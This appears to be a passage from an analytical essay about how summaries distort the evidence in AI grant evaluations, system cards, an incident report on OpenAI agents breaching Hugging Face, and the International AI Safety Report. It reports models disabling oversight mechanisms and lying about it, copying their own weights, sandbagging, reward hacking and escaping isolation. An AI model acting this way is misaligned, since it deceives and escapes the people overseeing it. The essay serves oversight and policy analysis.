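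Karnofsky's reasons seem strong for political campaigns and weaker for a training programme such as ARENA, which has few opponents and is easy to explain. For such grants, a funder could publish three more sentences from the internal write-up, giving the main reason for the grant, the strongest objection and the result that would count as failure. An objection about the recipient's leadership might put off other donors, so the recipient should see the text first. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* already allowed for this step.

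More donors now depend on these judgements. Coefficient Giving says that over 20 other philanthropists want to hear about AI grants it recommends, and its *Custom grant portfolios* mentions a private donor who chooses AI safety grants one at a time from its recommendations. Donors this large can presumably ask for the reasoning, but someone with a few thousand dollars to give has only the public paragraph.

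### Two accounts of ControlAI

Donors considering ControlAI, which briefs legislators about superintelligence, can read two accounts of what it has achieved. Andrea (2026), who works there, posted excerpts from its 2025 impact report, which covers December 2024 to January 2026. On the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their time and money, lgonza and a co-author evaluated ControlAI's work in the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures up to 5 May 2026.

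| | Andrea's excerpts | lgonza's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with | ControlAI's mission, then its results | A conflict of interest, then a comparison with other campaigns |
| Main figure | More than 110 UK lawmakers support the campaign | 125 parliamentarians signed its statement in 16 months |
| Other outcomes | Briefings, debates, media coverage, videos, messages to lawmakers | Debates and a proposed amendment to a bill |
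| Comparison | None | Eight other UK campaigns |
| Causation | ControlAI's work "led to" debates and hearings | Uncertain, but ControlAI was "the major contributor" |
| Cost | A "small budget" and fewer than 15 people | About three staff on UK parliamentary work, with no budget |

The evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI could comment on their draft. The evaluators disclose this before giving any results, so readers can take it into consideration, but donors still have no independent evaluation.

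Both accounts rely on the number of lawmakers who back ControlAI's campaign, so funders need to know what those lawmakers signed. lgonza and the co-author print the statement in full. Signatories agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they support binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The statement doesn't call for the ban that ControlAI wants, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many lawmakers would support one.

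The evaluation makes a more useful claim than the impact report because it compares ControlAI with other campaigns. It finds that ControlAI gained about 94 signatories a year, or 31 for each member of staff working on Parliament, a better rate than grassroots campaigns such as Zero Hour, which seeks support for a climate and nature bill. But its own figures don't clearly support that ranking. Zero Hour gained about 45 supporters a year with one or two parliamentary staff, or 22 to 45 each. With one and a half staff, its rate would be almost the same as ControlAI's. ControlAI does better when everyone who worked for each campaign is counted, with roughly 6 to 10 signatories per person a year against Zero Hour's 3, but most of Zero Hour's people were volunteers.

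Andrea makes the strongest causal claim, writing that ControlAI has "proven" that engaging democratic institutions directly on this risk works. About half of the UK lawmakers it briefs go on to support the campaign. But this figure, like García Martínez's, covers only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting, with no control group. lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that media coverage might have led some lawmakers to the same view, but they credit ControlAI with most of the change because they found such strong statements from parliamentarians only in the UK. This is some evidence, but the UK differs from other countries in many other ways. For example, it hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023. Lawmakers signed after briefings, so ControlAI probably persuaded some of them, but the timing doesn't show how many.

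The evaluators conclude that funding ControlAI is likely to be among the most cost-effective options for people who take the risk of extinction from superintelligence seriously. This goes well beyond their evidence, because they give no budget and compare ControlAI only with campaigns on subjects such as climate change, Palestine and Europe. A funder choosing between ControlAI and a research group would need to know how much each reduces AI risk per dollar. The evaluation supports the narrower conclusion that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians quickly for a small team that started with no contacts.

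### Activity reported as impact

Andrea lists more than 160,000 messages that constituents in the US and UK sent to lawmakers. This total measures activity, and the evaluation contains a better guide to its effect. UK subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent over 10,000 emails, which the evaluators estimate led directly to about 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every one or two thousand emails. Torchbearer Community also reports 140,000 messages that it sent to lawmakers "along with ControlAI". Many of these are probably the same messages, so a donor who added the two totals could count them twice.

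Signatures are closer to impact than emails, and legislation is closer still. In March 2026 MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI has also drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this type, which individual members introduce without government backing, very rarely become law. A summary should therefore name the furthest step a project has reached and what still has to happen before anyone is safer.

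### Figures more precise than their inputs

Suppose the invented fellowship cost $600,000. Dividing this by the 14 people who now work in AI safety gives $42,857 each, but that figure is misleadingly precise because an unknown number of them would have found such jobs anyway. If the fellowship made the difference for between 2 and 9 people, it cost between $67,000 and $300,000 for each additional person. The funder should see that range, because a competing programme at $150,000 per additional person might be better or worse.

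Estimates of catastrophic risk are much less certain. Open Philanthropy says its rough calculations for this kind of grant focus on how much the grant might reduce the chance of a global catastrophe. Such an estimate might multiply the probability of the catastrophe, the share of that risk that a line of research could remove, and the share of the research that the grant would pay for. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3) in either direction.

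A calculation like this still helps identify the guess that matters most, but two decimal places in the answer are meaningless. EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach* treats expected value, the sum of possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, as a way of thinking, and grantmakers needn't calculate it for every grant.

### Assumptions that nobody states

When applicants and funders agree about AI, they can easily leave the most doubtful step in the argument out of a summary because neither thinks to question it. Open Philanthropy told technical applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its concerns, in particular that AI systems could develop goals nobody gave them. It described this possibility as speculative. If an applicant repeats the concern without that qualification, the funder will probably not object, and a later donor who reads the summary may take the risk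 as established.

Both accounts of ControlAI rest on an assumption of this kind, that campaigning against superintelligence does more good than other work on AI policy. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* disputes this, and thinks it is still unclear whether calling for an immediate international moratorium works better than building support for the UK's AI Security Institute and for better testing. Signature counts can't show which approach works better.

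A summary can disclose such assumptions, as Muehlhauser did in a report on consciousness. He told readers that he had held four key views before he began, so they shouldn't treat those views as findings. A grant summary could do the same in one sentence: "We assume that restricting the most powerful AI systems is more useful than testing them, but we have not compared the two." The imaginary friend who expects the grant to fail should also be someone who doesn't share the funder's view of AI, or the assumption may go unquestioned.

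## Summaries written for and by AI companies

AI companies test their own models, judge the results and write the summaries that legislators, funders and journalists quote. Their main document is the system card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. It developed from the "model card", which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model. Cards have since grown much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which the company released in July, runs to more than 190 pages, with a three-page executive summary.

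### From the test to the public

According to that card, Anthropic staff first test several versions of a model during training and decide whether it crosses the thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks. The results then go into a system card, which covers one new model and appears on the day of its release, and a risk report, which covers all the company's models and appears on a separate schedule. A card therefore mainly has to explain how the new model changes the latest risk report.

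Several people handle the findings before anyone outside the company sees them. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi writes that for an earlier Anthropic model, one team ran the tests, a second team criticised its work, the officer in charge of the scaling policy received the result, and the chief executive decided. OpenAI's 2025 framework is similar. An internal advisory group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a board committee oversees them.

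| Step | Who usually writes | Interest that could affect the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The developer's evaluators, with some outside testers | Finishing before the launch; for outsiders, keeping access to future models |
| Risk assessment | Safety staff | Being accurate, while working for a company that wants to release the model |
| Opening summary | Safety staff, probably with legal and communications colleagues | Being accurate without alarming customers or inviting lawsuits |
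| Briefing for executives and the board | Senior staff | Getting a clear decision on time |
| Report to a regulator | Compliance staff | Meeting the legal duty without volunteering more |
| Launch page | Marketing staff | Selling the model |

The interests in the table follow from people's jobs and don't show that anyone has skewed a result. But readers can't easily check, because the front of a card rarely shows who wrote it. By contrast, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names its four authors and two internal reviewers, and Anthropic published the internal review along with an independent one by METR, the organisation that measures time horizons.

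### Weapons findings in the Opus 5.5 summary

Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The executive summary briefly describes the model's strengths, then covers the scaling policy, starting with chemical and biological weapons. The policy has two thresholds for these. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a known type of weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new type. Anthropic writes that it treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

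Most readers will miss the caveat in the word "treat". In the body of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic explains that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, so it assumes the model does, to be conservative. A journalist who read only the summary could easily report that Anthropic had found its model able to help amateurs build weapons.

The body of the Opus 5 card also rates the catastrophic risk that remains in this category after safeguards as "low but still not negligible". The card's executive summary omits that rating, and the corresponding paragraph for Opus 5.5 doesn't give one either. An official responsible for biological security who read only the summary would learn which capabilities Anthropic assumes the model has, but not how much risk it thinks remains.

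The Opus 5.5 summary is better than its predecessor on CB-2 because it explains that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold. The conclusion is therefore only as strong as the one about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had acknowledged some uncertainty about CB-2 three weeks earlier, in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, but the paragraph on Opus 5.5 does not mention it.

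Assessing a new model by comparing it with an old one saves a lot of work and is often reasonable, but developers tend to leave the old assessment's caveats out of the new one. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, describes a case in which Anthropic produced no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because the model was no more advanced than Mythos Preview, and instead applied Mythos Preview's risk profile to it.

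### What outside testing adds

A model that could do most of an AI company's research might speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to manage it. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5.5 summary that the model "remains far from substituting" for its researchers and engineers, and that the company's internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. This is more informative than the July summary for Opus 5, which mentioned only a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, because it gives a number and makes clear that Anthropic did the measuring.

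In the next sentence, Anthropic writes that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination", a claim that is weaker than it looks. In a text included in the body of the card, METR (2026) calls its evaluation preliminary. METR had access to the model over ten business days and tested it on five tasks. It wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR states that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. It worked under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

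"Consistent with" describes such a test fairly, but an executive or an official could take the sentence to mean that an outside body had confirmed the finding. A slightly longer version would be safer: "METR's preliminary evaluation was consistent with this, but did not test whether the model crosses our threshold."

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, has changed over the past year:

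| Date | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on deployed models | Very low, "but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Risk report | Very low |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 card | Very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models" |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 card | Very low |
| August 2026 | Risk report | Low |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card | Low rather than very low |
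| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 card | Low |

These ratings aren't perfectly comparable because some cover one model and others cover several. But the change in August was deliberate. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings.

In the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic writes that its overall assessment "remains" that this risk is low. That is true compared with August, but a customer who last read the Opus 5 card in July couldn't tell from this sentence that the rating had got worse. Anthropic wasn't hiding the change, which it explained in the summary of its 1 September card, but it could have added "raised from 'very low' in August" here. This would have taken little room. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 includes a comparison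 with earlier Sonnet models in the same sentence as the rating.

The one-word rating "low" also has to stand for a long argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August supports its rating with eight main claims of different strengths. According to its headings, models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely". If such misalignment exists, catastrophic harm from it is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. One listed limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make their good behaviour in tests weaker evidence. None of this appears beside the rating in the Opus 5.5 card. One sentence on which claim Anthropic trusts least would help a board more than the word "low", which the summary doesn't translate into a probability.

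The critique of the Opus 4.8 card makes a similar complaint about that model's "very low" rating. Its author doubts that the behavioural scores measure what they are supposed to, and notes that the AI models used as judges closely resemble the model under assessment. The author claims only that Anthropic's reassurance goes further than its evidence, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

### Which caveats reach the front

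Anthropic includes some bad results in its executive summaries. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that apply in normal use, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at a lower rate than any other model in the comparison. In July, the company reported a "surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 gave a confident answer while unsure. The main gap in these summaries is that readers learn where a model did badly, but much less about how far to trust the tests on which it did well.

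Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), omits more. Its opening paragraph on safety reports the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated test of behaviour. The paragraph says in general terms that the testing "still has limits", but leaves out the low refusal rate. The introduction names METR as one of the external evaluators just before a sentence about how well the model did on alignment. METR did not assess the model's alignment, but customers could think it did.

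Ratings can also draw attention away from more concrete problems. The Next Web argues that the most serious finding in the August risk report was in its fourth section, on chemical and biological weapons, while most press coverage led with the misalignment rating. Anthropic had introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on conversations with contractors. To reveal a failure like this, a summary needs to list a developer's safeguards and report whether they were switched on everywhere they should have been.

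### OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, is a numbered list of "the most important things to know" about the launch, whereas Anthropic's summaries cover each area of testing in turn. The overview is also the first section of the full system card, so readers of either document start with the same text.

OpenAI first says that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. This means that "with the right tools and access", Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI puts the condition in the same sentence as the finding, and a reader with no technical background can understand the explanation, unlike "CB-2".

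The overview also includes a result that is unfavorable to OpenAI. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* highlights OpenAI's admission that Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's. This matters to anyone who relies on such monitoring as a safeguard, and a company trying to hide it would have reported it only in the body.

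A ranked list is easier to use than a summary of each test area, but the company chooses the ranking. A hospital might care more about errors in medical advice than about cyberattacks. The hospital would also need to know that the system card has changed since the launch. OpenAI (2026) records in a list of dated corrections that it revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions on 22 September because it had misconfigured the original test. It also added a note that day saying it had updated some of its alignment tests. Anyone who quotes a system card should therefore give the date of the version they read.

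### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish summaries when they release a new frontier model. These must cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risks, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The requirement does not cover lesser harms such as ordinary fraud.

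The Act allows a developer to meet the requirement through a larger document, such as a system card. The developer does not have to put the required summary in the executive summary, so it could be on page 150. METR's account of its limited role in testing Opus 5.5 is the kind of information the Act requires, and Anthropic published it in the body of the card.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This may be its most important provision for executive summaries. The ban seems broad enough to cover a summary that misleads only by omission, but a developer could argue that it left out a caveat in good faith, to save space.

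The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has similar provisions. Companies can sign the code voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They also promise to publish "a summarised version" of both documents, including "high-level descriptions" of the results of their risk assessments. The promise applies only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, which gives signatories considerable discretion.

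Both systems give regulators information that the public doesn't get. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. State law exempts these summaries from public records requests. The danger can come from internal use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that OpenAI had never released was the main driver of the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers must publish a risk summary only when they release a model, so the public might never have seen one for that model.

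### What redaction hides

SB 53 lets developers remove text to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The EU code also lets signatories omit commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards.

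Security is a strong reason for some redaction. A useful risk report has to explain how safeguards might fail, which could also help someone defeat them. Anthropic's August report has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models and the important limitations of that monitoring. If the appendix listed every gap, a malicious employee would know where to work unobserved. Biological test results could also show attackers which steps a model performs well, and so where it would help them most.

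Redacting text for commercial reasons is harder to justify to the public than redacting it to prevent misuse. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it removed text that would increase the risk of misuse and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. Unless the company labels each redaction, readers can't tell which reason applies. They also can't tell whether the missing text supports the conclusion or weakens it. An executive summary of a redacted report usually doesn't show where text was removed.

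An outside reviewer who sees the full text can partly solve this problem. For its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave all the redacted text to METR and to an internal team of critics, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. The public then had to trust METR rather than the company alone, which is an improvement, although METR depends on developers for access. An executive summary could give the reviewer's verdict in one line, along with roughly how much text the company removed.

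### Two reports on one incident

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent one. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages. Few decision makers will have read both in full, so the first pages matter.

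*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the limits of the investigation before presenting any findings. At the top of the first page, the investigators state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They then give their names and employers, and explain that they worked at OpenAI's offices for only six days in total.

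The technical report by OpenAI (2026) begins with a contents list, and its introduction starts on page 4. Many of the headings are complete claims, so someone who only skims the list still gets a message. In one heading, OpenAI claims that the guardrails in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This may well be true, but the models in the incident were operating under reduced safeguards, so the claim is about what would have happened elsewhere. The headings of the action plan emphasize repair, describing OpenAI as "hardening", "increasing", "accelerating" and "centralizing" various protections.

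OpenAI's shorter public statement opens by admitting that its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems. But its account begins in July, and the full report goes back further. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* led with OpenAI's finding that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with several warning signs that the company had missed or failed to act on. These are probably the most important facts in the report for a regulator, because they concern how well OpenAI supervises its own research.

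The independent report can't fill this gap. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The web version of the report by Wijk and colleagues gives a wider range, 26 June to 13 July. Neither range includes May, so readers have to rely mostly on OpenAI for an account of how the behaviour began. The two reports also aren't entirely separate sources, because OpenAI (2026) said in a July update that the outside assessment would inform its own report.

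A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* accuses OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wants investigators to have the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. METR has since argued for more thorough inquiries too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Even so, the short investigation was worth having, and its report states its limits prominently.

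### Summaries for firms that use AI

An AI developer's board has to oversee decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release. Most company boards instead have to decide whether to use a model that somebody else built, and for what. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote *AI and cyber security: what you need to know* (2024) for managers, board members and senior executives without a technical background. The questions it suggests they ask include who is accountable for the security of their organisation's AI tools, what the worst outcome would be if a tool failed, how the organisation would respond to a serious incident, and whether it understands its suppliers.

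A system card answers few of these questions. A bank's directors don't need to know whether a model could replace a weapons scientist. They do need to know how often it makes things up and whether outsiders can hijack it through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 covers both points, but a director would have to pick them out of separate paragraphs on alignment and agents. A note to the bank's board could put them together:

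> Claude Opus 5 is more accurate overall than the previous version, but it invents facts slightly more often and sometimes sounds certain when it is not. Its developer reports that it is better at resisting instructions hidden in documents and web pages. We have not tested either point on our own work. The board should decide which results staff must check before customers see them, and who is responsible if a check fails.

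The first two sentences summarise the developer's findings, and the third qualifies them. The last sentence is about the bank, and no developer could have written it. The note should also give the model's version, because a supplier can replace a model within months, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.

### Proposed reporting standards

Summaries of evaluations are hard to check when the full report leaves out basic details. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a remedy in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for what developers should publish about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It covers six topics:

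1. which threat the test relates to, and what result would cause concern
2. how the testers built and scored it
3. which version of the model they tested, and how hard they tried to get its best performance
4. how the model performed
5. how people or other systems performed on the same test
6. how the developer got from the results to its conclusion

The standard includes a template for developers, and outsiders can use the same criteria to judge a published report. The Opus 5.5 summary states that the model "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1. To support that statement under the standard, Anthropic would need to provide, elsewhere in the card, both models' scores, human results for comparison, and an explanation of how large a difference would have changed the decision.

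The last of these would be worth including in the executive summary itself. A developer could write that it would have applied stricter safeguards if the model had passed a particular test, just as a grant applicant can name the result that would count as failure. Readers would then know how close the decision was and could hold the company to the same standard for its next model.

STREAM is voluntary and designed for one area of risk, though many of its criteria would also suit tests of cyber capabilities. Because the standard is about reporting, a developer could meet most of the criteria by thoroughly documenting a poor test.

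## How a long scientific assessment is cut to a few pages

Summarizing a scientific assessment means leaving out much more than summarizing a system card, because an assessment covers a whole field rather than one model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a three-page executive summary, with roughly 45 pages of main text for each page of summary. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in August 2025, published a preliminary report in July 2026. That report also has a three-page executive summary, but its main text is only 36 pages, or 12 for each page of summary.

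The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offers the summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. Some officials can therefore read only the summary, as with the 2024 interim report.

### The layers of the International AI Safety Report

The 2026 report comes in several lengths:

| Layer | Length | Contents |
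|---|---|---|
| Key developments | One page | Seven changes since January 2025 |
| Executive summary | Three pages | Findings on capabilities, eight risks and ways to manage them |
| Extended Summary for Policymakers | 20 pages, published separately | The main findings in more detail, with figures |
| Key information boxes | Up to a page at the start of a section | The main points of that section |
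| Full sections | About 5 to 15 pages each | Studies, references, evidence gaps, possible safeguards and challenges for policymakers |

The key developments page lists only what changed, though readers could easily mistake it for a short version of the whole report. It would omit a serious risk if little new evidence about it appeared in 2025. The page has no entry for job losses, manipulation or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A minister with time for one page would do better to read the first page of the executive summary.

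The Extended Summary for Policymakers uses full-sentence findings as headings, and the executive summary has some too. Such a heading has to be true of everything below it. The executive summary lists all eight risks under "Real-world evidence for several risks is growing". One of the eight is loss of control, for which the full text mostly cites laboratory experiments. The word "several" makes the heading accurate, but a hurried reader could easily miss it.

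The extended summary also gives references only for the data in its figures. The full text cites studies with numbered references and uses an asterisk to mark work that comes mainly from AI companies. Readers of the shorter versions can't tell which findings rest on a company's own research. The IPCC partly solves this problem by putting section numbers in brackets after the statements in its summaries, which takes little space.

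### Loss of control, from eight pages to none

The full report's eight-page section on loss of control describes three conditions that would have to occur together. AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, such as hiding their behaviour from the people who monitor them and carrying out long plans. They would also need a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully. The most discussed cause is misalignment, which could arise if developers specify a goal badly or if a model learns the wrong lesson from its training. Finally, people would have to deploy the systems in an environment that gave them the opportunity to do harm. The section names three features of such an environment: how critical the systems the AI interacts with are, what it can access, and what it is permitted to do.

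The evidence mainly concerns the first two conditions. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In another, researchers told a model that certain files were its own code and parameters, and it copied them to new servers. Models have also scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. But the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and at the time of writing they couldn't operate on their own long enough to cause a loss of control.

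The same report contains three shorter versions of this section:

| Point in the full section | Key information box | Executive summary | Key developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible | Kept | Changed to "no clear path to regaining control" | Dropped |
| Some experts think human extinction is possible | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Experts disagree about how likely this is | Kept, with reasons | Dropped | Dropped |
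| Systems show early signs of the capabilities, but not enough | Kept | Systems "lack the capabilities" but are improving | Dropped |
| Misalignment makes the risk greater | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| The risk depends on where people deploy AI | Mentioned briefly | Dropped | Dropped |
| Models can recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Governments could set rules on access and permissions | Replaced by a general need to prepare | Dropped | Dropped |

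The executive summary covers the subject in three sentences and 76 words. Almost half of those words are about testing, and they combine two findings that the full section treats separately. One is that a model can recognise a test. The other is reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a good score without doing what its developers wanted. Combining them does little harm, because both make a good test result less reassuring.

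Only the finding about testing remains on the key developments page, and the term "loss of control" no longer appears. A reader of that page could reasonably see the problem as a technical one for the people who run tests.

### Does the executive summary mislead?

Whether the summary is enough depends on what the reader has to decide. A legislator considering whether to fund better safety tests would probably reach the same decision from the summary as from the full section, since the summary includes the main reason to fund them.

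The summary could mislead an official who decides what AI agents may do in a power grid. It states that current systems lack the capabilities to pose a loss of control risk, so the official might reasonably leave the matter for later. The full section also states that the danger isn't immediate, but adds that today's decisions will affect whether future systems are dangerous. The official could act on this fuller account, which lists rules on access and permissions among those decisions and notes that restricting AI in critical environments may reduce its benefits.

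Bengio and colleagues say in the executive summary that economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs, but they don't mention the disagreement about loss of control. The full text describes a wider split on that question, with some experts thinking extinction plausible and others thinking such outcomes implausible. Someone setting priorities for a national research budget would want to know about a risk that might be very unlikely but would be extremely severe.

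The summary could include most of this in about the same space:

> In a loss of control scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and some think it could lead to human extinction. As of late 2025, AI systems lacked the necessary capabilities but showed early signs of them in laboratory tests. The risk also depends on whether the systems' goals conflict with people's intentions and on what access and permissions people give them.

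This version is two words longer than the original. It leaves out the finding about testing, which would fit well in the summary's later paragraph on the "evaluation gap". Bengio and colleagues already explain there that pre-release tests do not reliably predict risk.

### Who decides the wording

The International AI Safety Report's writers had full discretion over its content, so no government could have ordered these cuts. Subject experts reviewed the early drafts. Senior academic advisers, representatives of companies and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations then reviewed a combined draft. The panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writers incorporated comments where they thought it appropriate. The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which all build the systems the report assesses.

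Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report, but it carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent his views or those of any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. This lets people with very different opinions work on one document, though it also makes it hard to tell who agrees with what.

The descriptions of authorship have also become less exact in places. According to the page on the report's process, a team of over 30 people wrote it. The introduction puts the "writing team" at over 100 experts, a total that includes the advisory panel. The executive summary refers more carefully to "guidance from" over 100 experts. A journalist could understandably, but wrongly, report that 100 experts had agreed on the findings.

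The number of countries could be misstated in the same way. The executive summary mentions nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations". Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) list 29 countries plus the UN, the OECD and the EU in a web notice for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so shortening the phrase to "more than 30 countries" would make it false. The list does not include the United States, where many of the leading developers are based.

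The members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also had full discretion, and they serve in a personal capacity. The panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" in which nobody has to endorse every point. In its disclaimer, it calls the agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning that it wasn't unanimous. Broad consensus is a stronger claim than Bengio and colleagues make, since 40 named people broadly agree with the findings, but readers can't tell which findings some members reject.

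The panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements, but its executive summary doesn't describe any. In the main text, the panel states that current research doesn't allow a clear conclusion about how AI affects the labour market. It contrasts a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI with effects close to zero in Denmark. A labour minister reading the summary would learn only that AI risks displacing workers if countries fail to invest in skills and institutions. After reading the full report, the minister might still pay for retraining, but would probably want to evaluate a small programme first.

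### What government approval changes

The IPCC's line-by-line approval gives governments much more power over its summaries. The scientists who wrote the chapters attend the approval session and can object to a change that contradicts the evidence. If the approved summary differs from a chapter, they may adjust the chapter to make it consistent with the summary.

In *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (2021), De Pryck studied the approval of the summary of the IPCC's 2014 synthesis report. She treats the summary as a consensus that experts and governments produce together, and not only as a condensed version of the science. At the approval session, governments couldn't agree on a box about the article of the UN climate convention that sets the aim of preventing dangerous climate change, so the summary appeared without it.

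Government approval can also remove most of a summary's explanations while keeping its headings. Robert Stavins, an economist, helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the IPCC's 2014 report on reducing emissions. In an open letter after the approval session, he wrote that governments had deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's text on his subject, including nearly all the explanations and examples under the headings. He suggested that "Summary by Policymakers" would be a better name than "Summary for Policymakers." He was defending his own chapter, so others at the session may have seen the cuts differently.

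The approved text is also hard to read. *Linguistic analysis of IPCC summaries for policymakers and associated coverage* (Barkemeyer et al., 2016) applied readability formulas and automated analysis of emotional tone to the summaries published between 1990 and 2014. It found that their readability was low and stayed about the same, despite the IPCC's efforts to communicate better, while coverage in newspapers and scientific magazines became easier to read and more emotive.

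This doesn't prove that approval makes summaries hard to read, because there was no unapproved version for comparison and scientists can write difficult prose on their own. Readability formulas also depend on things like word and sentence length, so they don't measure whether an official understood the text. But negotiators who add a qualification to satisfy one country have little reason to shorten the sentence afterwards, so approval probably makes some difference.

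### Ownership or speed?

The main argument for approval, and a strong one, is that governments find it harder to dismiss a finding their own representatives accepted word by word. A negotiator can quote an IPCC summary to another government without first defending its authors. Nobody can use the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel's report in quite this way.

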